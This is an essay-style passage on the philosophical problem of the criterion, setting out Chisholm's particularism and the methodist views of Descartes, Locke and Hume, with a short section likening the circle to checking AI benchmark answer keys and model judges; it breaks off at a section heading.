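# The problem of the criterion: particularism, methodism and the evaluation of AI systems

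## The circle between knowing truths and knowing how to tell them

The problem of the criterion is a puzzle in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. To know which propositions are true, we seem to need a criterion, meaning a rule, test or method for telling true propositions from false ones. But to know that a criterion is correct, we seem to need to check its results against propositions we already know to be true. So we apparently cannot have either kind of knowledge without first having the other. Ancient Greek sceptics used the puzzle against rival schools, and its old name, the diallelus, comes from a Greek term for circular reasoning.

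In *The Problem of the Criterion*, a lecture that first appeared in 1973, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1982) was tempted to say that nobody has begun to philosophise until they have faced this puzzle and seen how unappealing all the solutions are. Epistemologists discuss it today mainly because of him, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*. He counted three responses. Particularists start from particular things that we know and work out criteria from those. Methodists start from a criterion and use it to decide which particular beliefs are good. Criterion sceptics hold that neither can come first, so we have neither. Later philosophers added a fourth response, in which we adjust our judgments about cases and our general principles to each other until they fit, a state called reflective equilibrium.

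### Sorting apples and sorting beliefs

Chisholm borrows an illustration from Descartes. Someone with a pile of apples throws away the bad ones so that the rot doesn't spread. Descartes thought that bad beliefs infect good ones in the same way, so we should go through all our beliefs, discard the bad ones and rely on the rest. We already know how to sort apples, because good ones have a certain look, feel and taste, and anyone who doubts that the look is a reliable sign can bite into a few. We don't start with such a method for beliefs, because how to sort them is the question we are asking.

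Suppose somebody proposes a method for telling good beliefs from bad. Some methods are bad, so we need a way of telling which are good, and a method for choosing methods raises the same question again. In practice most people point to science and common sense. They say that if you observe carefully and follow logic and the theory of probability, you will end up with more good beliefs than bad. Chisholm thinks this is doubtless true, but asks how we know it. If we reply that these methods work, we mean that they produce good beliefs, and we could only have noticed that if we could already tell good beliefs from bad. The sceptic can then ask why we needed the method.

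The apple-sorter escapes the circle because biting an apple tests it without relying on any theory about how good apples look. Much of the disagreement among the rival answers is about whether there is a similarly independent test for beliefs.

### The argument and its premises

Chisholm puts the issue as two pairs of questions:

(A) Which things do we know, and how far does our knowledge reach?

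(B) How can we tell, in a given case, whether we know something, and by what criteria?

His sceptic holds that we cannot answer A until we have answered B, and cannot answer B until we have answered A, so that we can answer neither. The word "until" hides a difficulty. Krister Talvinen (2009), in *The Inevitability of Skepticism*, a book-length study of the problem, points out that it can mean two things. It may be about time, so that we must have one answer earlier than the other. Or it may be about support, so that our knowledge of the one rests on our knowledge of the other. If the sceptic means support, the two premises alone prove nothing, since two things can lean on each other and both stay up. The sceptic has to add that support cannot run in a circle. With that addition, the argument goes:

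1. Cases need a criterion. Our knowledge that particular propositions are true must rest on knowledge of a correct criterion.
2. A criterion needs cases. Our knowledge that a criterion is correct must rest on knowledge that particular propositions are true.
3. Nothing can be prior to itself. Knowledge of cases, taken as a whole, cannot rest on itself by way of criteria, and knowledge of criteria cannot rest on itself by way of cases.
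4. Therefore we know neither which particular propositions are true nor which criteria are correct.

To see that the conclusion follows, suppose we did know some cases. By premise 1, that knowledge would rest on a criterion, and by premise 2, our knowledge of the criterion would rest on cases. Knowledge of cases would then rest on knowledge of cases, which premise 3 rules out. The same steps, starting from a criterion, show that we don't know any criteria either.

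Particularists such as Chisholm reject premise 1 because they think we can know that this is a hand without first applying any test. They keep premise 2 because they get their criteria from such cases. Methodists reject premise 2 and keep premise 1. Criterion sceptics accept all three premises and the conclusion. People who revise cases and criteria together reject premise 3. Some of them, such as Andrew Cling in 1994, also grant the sceptic premises 1 and 2. Others, such as Michael DePaul, begin with beliefs of both sorts and leave open whether we could have started with either sort alone. Each response assumes something that the other parties deny, as Chisholm conceded about his own.

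If "prior" means earlier in time, premise 3 is trivially true, and the reviser has to attack premises 1 and 2 by saying that neither cases nor criteria need to come first. Robert Amico, who wrote a book on the problem in 1993, read the argument in terms of time and concluded that what it requires is impossible, like squaring a circle, so there is nothing left to worry about. Talvinen thinks instead that the ban on circular support is an assumption that needs defending. Without a defence, he thinks, Chisholm's argument is not a real paradox, because a paradox needs premises that we find ourselves accepting.

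Banning all circular support seems a little hasty. The ban is hard to resist in small cases. For example, if my only reason for thinking a witness honest is that he says he is, I have no reason to think so. But it is uncertain whether the ban also applies to a large body of cases and criteria that support one another at many points, and sceptics and revisers disagree mostly about this.

### Sextus, Montaigne and Mercier

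The puzzle came out of a quarrel between ancient schools. Stoics and Epicureans held that nature gives us the means to tell truth from falsehood with certainty, but they disagreed about what those means are. The candidates included sense impressions, preconceptions and feelings. Tigani's *Criterion of truth and common beliefs* explains that the later Stoics made the account of the criterion the first part of logic. The Pyrrhonian sceptics opposed both schools, and set an equally strong argument against every argument so as to suspend judgment. We know about them mainly from *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, which Sextus Empiricus wrote around 200 CE.

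The argument appears in book 2 of that work, in a passage that Luciano Floridi (1993), in *The problem of the justification of a theory of knowledge*, treats as the first statement of the problem. Philosophers disagree about the criterion. To settle the disagreement we need "an accepted criterion by which we shall be able to judge" it, but we cannot have one until we have settled the disagreement. Sextus then rejects two ways out. He does not let his opponents simply assume a criterion, and if they judge it by another criterion, they must judge that one too, and so on without end. He closes with a second circle, in which a demonstration needs a demonstrated criterion and the criterion needs an approved demonstration.

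Sextus Empiricus gives his reason for refusing bare assumptions in book 1, where he sets out the Five Modes, general sceptical arguments that the later sceptics handed down (disagreement, endless regress, relativity, assumption and circularity). He argues that if one party may assume something, an opponent may assume the opposite and deserves no less belief. He suspends judgment on whether there is a criterion, because the arguments on each side look equally plausible. Talvinen quotes him disowning the conclusion that there is none, which would be one more dogma. The sceptics did keep a criterion for action, which was to go by how things appear, eat when hungry, follow law and custom, and practise a craft.

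In the late sixteenth century, the French essayist Michel de Montaigne took up the argument in his "Apology for Raymond Sebond", in a passage Floridi quotes in the original. Montaigne wrote that we would need an instrument to judge the appearances we receive from things. To verify the instrument we need a demonstration, and to verify the demonstration we need an instrument, and there we are on the wheel (*rouet*).

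Chisholm opens his discussion by paraphrasing this passage, but he replaces Montaigne's demonstration with prior knowledge of which appearances are true. His circle therefore runs between a criterion and the cases it sorts, rather than between a criterion and its proof, as in Sextus and Montaigne. The two circles are equivalent only if comparing a criterion's results with cases we already know is the sole way to prove the criterion good, and a methodist may well want to deny that.

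Chisholm came to the subject through two scholastic philosophers, Cardinal Désiré Mercier and his pupil P. Coffey. He quotes three conditions that Mercier, writing in the late nineteenth century, set for a criterion of truth. The criterion must be internal, because we can doubt any outside authority until the mind finds in itself a sufficient reason to trust it. It must be objective, which means that a feeling of certainty is not enough and that whatever produces the feeling must be adequate to reason. And it must be immediate, which means that it presupposes no further ground, since otherwise we would have to ask for the ground of that ground.

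It is hard to meet all of Mercier's conditions for a criterion at once. An immediate criterion rests on nothing else, so from the outside it looks just like the bare assumption that Sextus refused to allow. Mercier guards against this with the objective condition, which requires that the grounds of our assent be adequate and not merely feel adequate. But telling adequate grounds from those that only feel adequate is the same kind of sorting we started with.

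### Several questions under one name

Chisholm writes about true appearances in one place and genuine cases of knowledge in another, and commentators have argued ever since that "the problem of the criterion" refers to more than one problem.

The most general question is which propositions are true and how we can tell, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this version, which Cling also used, to cover the others. A criterion in this sense is a mark, other than truth itself, that a person can look for to tell which propositions are true. It differs from a definition of truth. Cling, in a passage that Talvinen quotes, remarks that we might understand what it would be for a proposition to be true and still be unable to tell the true ones from the false. For example, defining truth as agreement with the facts doesn't help anyone find out whether the number of stars is even. Descartes's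 rule that whatever he clearly and distinctly perceives is true would be a criterion, if it worked, because a person can look for clear and distinct perception. A criterion need not be perfect or cover every subject. Cling allows criteria that give only sufficient conditions, or only probable ones.

Chisholm's questions A and B ask something narrower, which of our beliefs amount to knowledge. A small child may know that the cat is asleep and have no opinion about what knowledge requires. For this reason the philosopher Mark Nelson, whom Talvinen discusses, calls the scepticism in Chisholm's lecture second-order. On this view, even if the scepticism were correct, we might still know a great deal about the world and lack only knowledge of which beliefs are knowledge. Talvinen disagrees, holding that a person who cannot know that he knows something does not know it. He admits that the dispute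 ends in a clash of intuitions that neither side can do much to settle.

Richard Fumerton's *The Problem of the Criterion* (2008) presents the problem as one about which methods philosophers should use to analyse concepts such as knowledge and to reach principles of reasoning and justification. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he separates the task of finding the sources of knowledge or justified belief, which he takes to be Chisholm's concern, from the task of finding the necessary and sufficient conditions for applying the concept. The question of where to begin also arises in the second task, since a philosopher might start with clear examples of knowledge and look for what they share, or start with a definition and use it to judge the examples. But a successful analysis would not show which propositions are true, and it would be compatible with nobody knowing anything.

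Amico argued that Chisholm wrongly believed himself to be discussing the same problem as Sextus. This has some merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* distinguishes modern scepticism, which questions whether knowledge is possible, from Pyrrhonian scepticism, which questions whether belief is rational. Floridi reads Sextus differently, as attacking theories of knowledge first and knowledge itself only by extension. Talvinen is more conciliatory, holding that Chisholm and Sextus both ask how to distinguish true beliefs from false ones, but that Chisholm's formulation captures only the circular part of Sextus's argument, which also deals with assumption and regress.

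### The circle and the regress of reasons

The regress of reasons is easy to confuse with the problem of the criterion. The regress starts from one belief. If the belief needs a reason, and that reason needs another, the chain either goes on for ever, returns to something already in it, or stops at a belief that has no reason behind it. The regress doesn't involve criteria, whereas the problem of the criterion involves two sorts of knowledge, knowing truths and knowing how to tell them, each of which seems to require the other. A person can have an answer to the regress and still be stuck in this circle. For example, someone who holds that certain beliefs are basic, and need no support from others, has ended the chain but still has to say how to tell basic beliefs from those that people merely refuse to argue for.

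The circle and the regress problem do meet at one point, which the numbered argument leaves out because it treats knowledge of cases as a whole. If we take single items instead, a case may rest on a criterion, which rests on a different case, which rests on a different criterion, and so on. This chain seems to escape the circle, since no item rests on itself and premise 3 therefore does not apply. Its only fault is that it has no end. To reject it, a sceptic has to add a premise from the regress problem, that endless chains support nothing, and Sextus did add it. Floridi regards the circle as the basic difficulty and Sextus's remarks about regress and assumption as secondary attacks, meant to stop people from getting round it. Cling, by contrast, came to treat the circle and the regress as two instances of a single inconsistent set of commitments about reasons.

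### The same circle in the testing of AI systems

People who test AI systems seldom use Chisholm's vocabulary, and applying his argument to their work is an interpretation. But the argument fits quite closely, at least for the general problem of which propositions are true and how we can tell.

The usual instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks come with an answer key, also called gold labels, which contains the answers or tests that the scorer treats as correct. For a multiple-choice exam, the key is a list of letters. For programming tasks, it is often a set of tests that the system's program has to pass. Tasks with no single right answer, such as summarizing a court judgment, need a grader, who may be a human expert or a model judge, which is an AI model that grades the outputs of AI models.

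To score a system's answers, a tester needs a key or a grader, and to trust either one, the tester needs to check it against some answers they already know to be right. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a system's answers match the key on 950 of them. The score is 95% whether the key is perfect and the system made 50 mistakes, or the system is perfect and the key contains 50 errors. To find out which is closer to the truth, somebody has to decide each of the 50 disputed questions, making a series of case judgments, or verdicts on one instance at a time. We can then ask the same questions about that person as we asked about the key. Mercier's demand that a criterion be internal applies here because a key is an outside authority, and a tester who accepts it without any reason of their own has only replaced doubt about the system with doubt about the key.

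The answer key plays two roles. It is a criterion for the system under test, because it separates right answers from wrong ones. But somebody usually wrote it entry by entry, and each entry is a judgment about a particular case that might be mistaken. A model judge is much more clearly a method. People want one because it can grade answers that nobody has examined, which is also why its verdicts on answers people have already checked matter so much.

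Sextus put every criterion in dispute at once, but a tester usually doubts only one answer key or one judge and can rely on everything else to check it. The tester can redo the sum, run the program or ask a second expert. These checks serve the same purpose as biting into an apple to see whether it is good. They fail when no available person can do the task reliably, or when checking an answer takes as much skill as producing it. The tester then has only the system, the key and the judge, all of them in question, and both of Chisholm's premises begin to look true.

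## Particularism: starting from cases we already know

Particularists avoid the circle by rejecting the sceptic's first premise, that knowledge of cases must rest on a criterion. Chisholm defended this answer and found it in the work of the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid and the twentieth-century English philosopher G. E. Moore.

### Reid's traveller and Moore's hand

Reid was reacting to David Hume, who held that our beliefs about the world must come from sense experience. As Chisholm reads him, Hume followed this rule until he could claim to know only that certain sensations were occurring. Reid compared such a philosopher to a sensible traveller who takes a wrong turning. The traveller suspects nothing while the road is good, but when it ends in a coal pit he can easily tell that he has gone wrong, and he may then work out what misled him. In the same way, someone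 whose theory implies that nobody knows whether other people exist can be sure that the theory has a fault before finding it.

Moore turned this into a comparison of certainties. Noah Lemos, in *Two Criticisms of the Commonsense Tradition*, quotes a 1919 essay in which Moore points to a finger, says that everyone present knows it is a finger, and challenges philosophers to find a contrary argument without some premise that is far less certain. Later he tried this on Bertrand Russell, who denied that we know for certain that this is a pencil. Moore found four assumptions behind the denial:

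1. We don't know such things immediately.
2. They don't follow from anything we do know immediately.
3. If so, our belief in them must rest on an analogical or inductive argument.
4. Nothing that rests on such an argument is certain knowledge.

Moore accepted the first three, but he thought it more rational to be certain that he knew this was a pencil than to be certain of any of the four. Philosophers call something a Moorean fact if we know it better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against it.

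Chisholm's particularism needs two claims, that we know particular cases and that those cases will yield criteria. A person can accept the first and doubt the second. Chisholm thought Moore an even better example of a particularist than Reid, but Moore may have accepted only the first claim. Joshua Anderson (2021), in *G. E. Moore and the Problem of the Criterion*, argues that Moore supplied the cases and had no interest in the criteria. In his "Proof of an External World", Moore held up one hand and then the other and concluded that external things exist. Some critics wanted a general account of how to prove statements like "Here is a hand", and he replied that he did not believe anyone could give one. Reid went further. According to Keith Lehrer, in *Common sense and skepticism*, Reid saw that it was not enough to show that Hume's theory conflicts with common sense, and that defenders of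 common sense also needed a better theory of the mind and of the evidence for commonsense beliefs.

### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Chisholm claims that we need no test to know that this is a hand. He relies on Spinoza's remark that, in order to know, "there is no need to know that we know", and admits that many reputable philosophers would disagree.

Lemos supports the point with Moore's own change of mind. Moore once thought he knew immediately that there was a pencil in front of him, but he was later inclined to agree with Russell that such knowledge must rest on an analogical or inductive argument. These views are incompatible, so at one time or the other Moore was wrong about how he knew. It is very hard to believe that this mistake kept him from knowing it was a pencil.

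Spinoza's remark covers a little less than Chisholm needs, however. To use the hand as a sample of knowledge, we have to know that we know it is a hand. If that further knowledge needed a criterion, the circle would start again. Moore had noticed this gap. He accepted that he could not know that he knew the pencil existed unless he knew that it existed, but he denied that the first piece of knowledge was based on the second, and claimed to know both immediately. Lemos likewise counts some beliefs about knowledge as common sense, such as the belief that people know their own names. A particularist who wants criteria of knowledge has to claim both that this is a hand and that we know it is. The second claim is more open to challenge, since we can be sure of the hand and have no opinion about knowledge. Someone who only wants to know which propositions are true doesn't need the second claim.

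### From seeming to see to seeing

Chisholm's account of how we get from particular cases, such as knowing that we have hands, to criteria begins by comparing the attitudes we can take toward a proposition. We can believe it, disbelieve it or withhold judgment, and he assumes that in a given situation one of these attitudes can be better than another from a purely intellectual point of view. He calls this relation epistemic preferability and takes it to be objective, so that anyone who prefers the worse attitude is making a mistake.

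According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*, one attitude is better than another if it better serves two aims that Chisholm took from William James: to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. A person who withheld judgment about everything would achieve only the second. Suppose you see a small furry animal with a tail in the distance and can't make out what it is. Believing that it is a dog serves the two aims better than denying that it is, but withholding judgment serves them best.

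From this relation Chisholm defines a scale, on which a proposition that reaches one level also reaches those below it.

| Standing for a person | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Certain | It is evident, and there is no other proposition that it would be better to believe |
| Evident | It is beyond reasonable doubt, and basing decisions partly on it is better than leaving it out |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Believing it is better than withholding judgment |
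| Acceptable | Withholding judgment is not better than believing it |
| Some presumption in its favour | Believing it is better than believing its negation |

Chisholm holds that knowledge requires the level of justification he calls evident. Speaking in a lecture hall, he said it was evident to him that many people were there. He counted as certain only that there seemed to be many. The claim that they would all be alive an hour later merely had some presumption in its favour.

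He then finds two sorts of thing that could be certain. The first is simple necessary truths, such as that all squares are rectangles, and the second is what he calls self-presenting states. A state is self-presenting if a person cannot be in it without it being evident to them that they are. Wishing to be on the moon is an example. Seeing a tree is not, because someone hallucinating may think they see one. But thinking that one sees a tree is self-presenting, and so is seeming to remember one.

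This leaves a gap between how things seem and how they are, and Chisholm fills it with a principle he credits to St Augustine, that it is more reasonable to trust the senses than to distrust them. We should treat the senses as innocent until we have some positive reason, on a particular occasion, to think them guilty on that occasion. The general fact that people sometimes hallucinate doesn't count. Remembering that somebody drugged you an hour ago does. He says the same about memory, and drafts two principles:

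(M) If it is evident to you that you seem to remember that a thing had some property, then it is beyond reasonable doubt for you that the thing had that property.

(P) If it is evident to you that you think you perceive that a thing has some property, then it is evident to you that it has that property.

Chisholm grades memory lower than perception. In his later work, he explained that when we remember having perceived something, either the memory or the original perception may have misled us.

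### The dog that looks like a sheep

Chisholm offered M and P only as a start and immediately said that they let in too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to P. A woman seems to see a sheep, but she knows that there are no sheep in the area and that many of the local dogs look like sheep. It is evident to her that she thinks she perceives a sheep, because that is a self-presenting state. P then implies that it is evident to her that the animal is a sheep. P is therefore false, since on her evidence she ought to think the animal is a dog.

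In the 1977 edition of his *Theory of Knowledge*, Chisholm therefore required that the person believe "without ground for doubt", meaning that nothing acceptable to the person, alone or in combination, tends to confirm that the belief is false. The woman's knowledge about the local animals is a ground for doubt, so the new principle does not apply to her.

He also lowered the grade. If she had no ground for doubt, it would be beyond reasonable doubt, but not evident, that she perceived a sheep, because people can misclassify what they see. He kept the higher grade for simple sensible qualities such as colour, shape and loudness. If you believe without ground for doubt that you are perceiving something red, it is evident that you are.

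These changes created a new difficulty, because we sometimes know that there is a cat on the roof, and being a cat is not a simple sensible quality. Chisholm answered that beliefs can strengthen one another. Suppose I see a cat on the roof today, seem to remember one there yesterday and the day before, and conclude that there is a cat there almost every day. Each of these four propositions is independent of the others, and the other three together tend to confirm it. He held that all the beliefs in such a set become beyond reasonable doubt, and that a perceptual belief in the set becomes evident if the person has no ground to doubt it.

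At each step, a judgment about a case forced a change in a rule. Chisholm compares this to the way Aristotle formulated the rules of the syllogism, by fitting them to inferences. Anyone can see, without knowing any logic, that "All men are animals; some animals are horses; so some men are horses" is a bad inference, so we have to reject any proposed rule that allows it. The case of the woman and the sheep gives us the same kind of reason to reject P, except that our verdict on her takes into account everything else she knows.

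Chisholm went on in this way for decades, often in seminars where colleagues raised counterexamples and he returned a week later with new definitions. *The Philosophical Lexicon*, a humorous dictionary, has a verb "to chisholm", meaning to make repeated small alterations to a definition. Chisholm regarded the result as a rough outline. The judgments about cases mostly stayed the same while the rules kept changing, which is some evidence for particularism, but the rules had not settled by the end.

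The repairs also cast doubt on Chisholm's claim that his criteria satisfy Mercier's three conditions, including immediacy. His reason was that whenever one of the criteria applies, the fact that it applies can be directly evident. That is plausible for P, which mentions only how things seem. It is harder to believe once the principle says that nothing else acceptable to you counts against the belief, since checking this could mean going through a great many beliefs.

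He also held that adequate criteria are necessary truths. John Greco explains why this is awkward in *Common Sense*, a review of a 2004 book by Lemos. If we know such principles with certainty, by reason alone, it is unclear how a judgment about a sheep could count against one. Lemos responds that what we know by reason can be less than certain, and that other considerations can overturn it. Certainty seems to be the right thing to give up, because the method doesn't work unless cases can refute principles.

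### Meeting a criterion that nobody has stated

Even if we don't use a test to pick out the starting cases, something has to make our beliefs about them knowledge rather than lucky guesses. Particularists can say that these beliefs meet a correct criterion which the knower has never formulated. This reply rejects the sceptic's first premise, that knowledge of a case must rest on knowledge of a criterion, because the belief only has to satisfy one.

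Lemos puts this in terms of supervenience, a relation in which facts of one sort depend on more basic facts and cannot differ unless the basic facts do. He grants that when somebody knows something, more basic facts explain why they know it, but we need not know what those facts are. Our mental states presumably depend on facts about neurons, yet people knew they were in pain long before anyone had heard of neurons. We can also know that a particularly vicious act is wrong without knowing whether that is because it fails to produce the best results or because it treats somebody as a mere means.

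Lemos also denies that the cases are knowledge because they are widely believed. Almost everyone believes that other people have bodies, but that isn't why we know it, just as wide condemnation isn't what makes an act wrong. Some of the best cases aren't common beliefs at all, since hardly anybody has an opinion about Moore's finger. A. C. Ewing complained that if scientists had deferred to common sense we would still believe in a flat earth. Lemos can agree that popular beliefs are often false, because he gives weight only to those that are knowledge.

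The Australian philosopher Howard Sankey, in *Relativism, Particularism and Reflective Equilibrium*, goes further and says what the criterion is by combining particularism with reliabilism, the view that a way of forming beliefs justifies them if it regularly leads to truth. He is arguing against relativists, who infer from the problem of the criterion that no standard for belief is better justified than another, so each culture's beliefs are justified only by its own standards. One standard he has in mind is the poison oracle, which the Azande consult about witchcraft and everyday misfortunes.

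Sankey replies that we find out which standards are good the same way we find out anything else, by looking at what happens when people use them and judging the results by particular things we know. Some standards do better than others, and those that don't reliably lead to truth give no justification, however firmly a culture holds them. Sankey thinks the relativist is wrong to accept the sceptic's assumption that we can't have knowledge until we have identified criteria.

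A relativist will ask how we came to know these particular things, and we will answer that we learned them by our own standards of observation and inference. Sankey accepts that this kind of reply begs the question, but it doesn't bother him. As a naturalist, he holds that philosophers should not demand more of knowledge than common sense and science do, and he thinks the sceptic's demands rest on a mistaken theory of knowledge.

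Another worry is that Sankey's reliabilism is itself a general claim about what justifies beliefs. If he assumes it at the outset, he has become a methodist. If he infers it from the cases, it is a result of particularism and can't entitle him to start from them. I think he could say that reliability justifies the starting beliefs whether or not anyone has yet worked out that it does, which is Lemos's point again. Sankey mentions that a naturalist could be a methodist, but thinks such a person would be choosing criteria arbitrarily.

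### The fanatic's list of cases

Since particularists begin without an argument for their cases, a fanatic could begin with different ones. He could say that he knows an angel spoke to him last night, examine this and similar episodes, and derive the criterion that vivid voices heard at night are a source of knowledge. Kant similarly complained that appealing to common sense when one has run out of reasons lets "the most superficial ranter" hold his own against a thorough thinker.

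Chisholm had fanatics in mind from the start, and describes his position as the healthy middle between people who claim to know too much and people who claim to know too little. His rule about the senses gives him a reply to some fanatics. He notes that people tend to become dogmatists under the influence of alcohol, drugs or strong religious and emotional experiences, and being drugged is a reason to distrust one's impressions at the time. But he derived the rule from ordinary cases, and a fanatic may not accept those cases as the starting point.

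Greco offers a more general defence of the ordinary cases. Our judgments about them are at least consistent and widely shared, whereas philosophical theories contradict one another and have few adherents, so only the judgments could be reliably formed. This argument works against a lone fanatic, but much less well against a large sect whose members agree. It also comes close to using agreement as a criterion of truth.

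It matters whose judgments count. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos tested theories of scientific method against the value judgments of elite scientists. Sankey's *Lakatosian Particularism* compares this approach with Chisholm's and favours Chisholm's, because Lakatos's has a weakness that Chisholm's lacks. One clear difference is that almost anybody can recognise a hand, but we would need some way of telling which scientists are the elite, and that already looks like a criterion.

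None of this would convert a consistent fanatic, but the particularist can say that failing to persuade him is different from not knowing. If there is a correct criterion, and our beliefs about hands meet it while his beliefs about angels don't, then we have knowledge and he lacks it, even if neither side can state the criterion. But this argument assumes that our beliefs are the ones that meet the criterion, and the fanatic can assume the same about his. I don't think particularists have a way round this, and Chisholm didn't claim to have one.

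### A criterion hidden in the choice

Another objection is that particularists rely on a criterion without admitting it. Chisholm says he knows that this is a hand but only believes that Mrs Jones is honest. The objector argues that something must lead him to count the first as knowledge but not the second, and that this is his criterion.

Some rule may well describe how Chisholm sorts cases, but people can follow a rule they can't state. English speakers say "big red bus" and wince at "red big bus", yet most of them couldn't give the rule for ordering adjectives, and they didn't have to justify it before they could hear that something was wrong. The sceptic needs the stronger claim that Chisholm must know his rule is correct before he can know that this is a hand, and the objection doesn't establish that.

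The charge of methodism is stronger against some of the general claims Chisholm makes explicitly. Michael DePaul found some methodism in Chisholm, and the working assumptions of his theory are one place to look for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm assumed that we know, more or less, what on reflection we think we know. This is a broad rule for sorting beliefs rather than a particular case, and he adopted it before deriving any other rules. He might call it a summary of the cases he accepts, but then it can't also be a reason for accepting them. His two aims of believing truths and avoiding errors are also general, and he used them from the beginning to explain what makes one attitude preferable to another.

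How much this matters depends on what particularism is. Greco, following DePaul, treats it as a method for building theories that starts from judgments about cases. A person could follow that method and end up with any theory of knowledge, including scepticism. Lemos, following Ernest Sosa, treats it as the claim that our knowledge of general principles depends on our knowledge of particular cases. A few unstated rules are not much of a problem for the method, since a philosopher can state and test them later, but they threaten the claim about dependence if our knowledge of the cases depends on knowing one of them. Chisholm never says exactly which he means, and Sankey finds remarks of his that fit each reading.

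### Amico, Chisholm and begging the question

In 1988 Robert Amico argued that Chisholm's solution was clearly unacceptable because it gives no good independent reason to reject methodism or scepticism, gives no good reason to prefer particularism, and by Chisholm's own admission begs the question. Chisholm says in the lecture that we can deal with the problem only by begging the question and that it would be unseemly to pretend otherwise. He adds that the sceptic is no better off, and that in favour of particularism "there is the fact that we do know many things, after all", which is the very claim in dispute.

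Chisholm replied to Amico that particularism is still the best of the three positions, because particularists can give a reasonable account of knowledge, while methodists and sceptics make no progress. He also said that he had never meant to solve the problem, because it "has no solution". The appeal to progress is weaker than it seems, since a reasonable account is presumably one that fits the cases the particularist starts from. A sceptic would say that Chisholm had only described his own assumptions. But the appeal does give someone who is undecided and wants a theory of knowledge a reason to prefer particularism to scepticism, because a sceptic can't offer such a theory.

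Lemos answers the charge more fully. He asks us to compare two claims, that all knowledge of external things requires proof, and that I know I have a body. We can tell that the second is more reasonable. He adds that we shouldn't ignore what we know merely because somebody disagrees, and that we can't know somebody disagrees unless we already know that there are other people with minds. His last point comes from Reid. The critic who demands a proof usually trusts reason and introspection without one, and Reid asked why he should believe reason more than perception, when "they both came out of the same shop".

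Reid's point works against a critic who trusts reason and doubts the senses, but not against a Pyrrhonian, who would suspend judgment about both and need not claim to know that anyone disagrees with him.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the criterion develops a deeper version of the charge, that particularists have no reasons at all, rather than just nothing to say to their opponents. Their starting cases are mere assumptions, and if they offered reasons for them, they would be starting somewhere else. Lemos would deny that a belief needs an argument to be justified. When I see a table, I don't infer that it is there from anything else I believe, and he thinks that perception gives me immediate knowledge of it, as introspection does of my pains. He points out that children and perhaps animals know things about the world around them, and could hardly have learned them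 through philosophical argument.

So the two sides disagree about whether a belief can be justified without resting on another belief. The particularist needs only to show that it can, and the examples of pain and simple arithmetic make that quite plausible. It is harder to show that a belief about a hand is justified in this way, and Chisholm did not think it was. He held that only the fact that we seem to see a hand is directly evident, and that the hand becomes evident through principles like P, which he had derived from cases like the hand.

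He rejected the empiricist form of methodism, but he said that we should remain open to the possibility that someone will find a better form.

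## Methodism: starting from a rule or method

Methodists deny the sceptic's second premise, that our knowledge of a criterion must rest on known cases. They think we can work out how to tell good beliefs from bad before we settle which beliefs are good. Chisholm thought the methodists he knew of had failed, but they had a good reason to try.

### Why confidence needs a check

Chisholm himself gives an example of the trouble. He once thought he knew that Mr Smith was honest, but Mr Smith turned out to be a thief. If Chisholm had drawn up his list of known cases before the theft came out, he would have included Mr Smith's honesty, and it would have seemed to him as good a case as many of the others.

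The methodist concludes that being sure of a case doesn't show that we know it, and that we need a check that doesn't rest on the same confidence. For example, a bookkeeper who is sure that a column comes to 4,817 can check the total by adding the column again from the bottom up. We often prefer a method to our own impressions, as when a hospital predicts relapses with a statistical formula instead of asking the clinicians.

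Particularists can reply that Chisholm found out about Mr Smith through other cases, such as missing money and a confession. Methodists will ask why the missing money should outweigh the earlier belief, and will say that the answer must be a rule about which evidence is better. But we may be able to see that one piece of evidence is better than another without being able to state a rule, as with the order of adjectives. So the example gives us a reason to check many of our beliefs, but not all of them.

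### Locke, Hume and Descartes

Empiricists hold that our knowledge of the world must come from the senses. Locke, as Chisholm reads him, held that we decide whether a belief is likely to be knowledge by checking whether it derives from sense experience. Hume turned this into a test for books. At the end of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he tells us to burn any volume that contains neither reasoning about quantity and number nor reasoning from experience about matters of fact, since it can contain only "sophistry and illusion".

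Descartes's criterion was clear and distinct perception. He meant perception by the intellect, as when we grasp that a triangle has three sides, rather than by sight or touch. The senses can mislead us, as when the sun looks small. So Descartes began by setting aside beliefs based on the senses, which Locke took as his standard.

In *The Raft and the Pyramid*, Sosa calls Hume "no less a methodist than Descartes". Both accepted that we can know only what is obvious and what we can deduce from it. Descartes concluded that we know about as much as his contemporaries supposed, while Hume concluded that science and common sense claim far too much. They disagreed because Descartes allowed more premises in his proofs. He argued that God exists, that a perfectly good being would not deceive us, and that our commonsense beliefs therefore can't be radically false. Later philosophers mostly rejected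 this argument because its principles are open to doubt. Hume allowed only what is obvious at a given moment through reason or experience. He found that he could not prove the rest of science and common sense from that, and concluded that we don't know it.

An example that Sosa uses to show how beliefs depend on one another also shows how strict their shared rule is. Someone's belief that driving will be dangerous tonight rests on other beliefs, such as that the road will be icy, that ice is dangerous, and that the forecast is reliable. Nobody can deduce from anything obvious that a forecast is reliable, so under the rule, without Descartes's God, nobody knows that the drive will be dangerous.

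Sosa remarks that particularists tend to oppose scepticism on principle, whereas a methodist has to be ready to accept scepticism or reject it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the criterion describes a methodist who adopts absolute certainty as the criterion and finds that no belief about the external world meets it. He becomes a sceptic about the external world but not a criterion sceptic, because he claims to know the correct criterion.

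The label "methodist" doesn't fit these philosophers perfectly. In the third of his *Meditations*, Descartes notices that he is certain he is a thinking thing, asks what makes him certain, and finds only that he perceives it clearly and distinctly. He seems to get his rule by generalising from this single known case. Hume supported his view that our simple ideas copy earlier sensations or feelings by challenging readers to find an exception, but he also gave one himself. A man who had seen every shade of blue except one could probably picture the missing shade. Hume thought the case too unusual to justify changing the rule, whereas Chisholm changed his rules whenever a case went against them. Mercier also classed Reid as a methodist, because he took Reid to defend his principles on the ground that a faculty called common sense produced them. Chisholm thinks Mercier was wrong.

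### Chisholm's two objections

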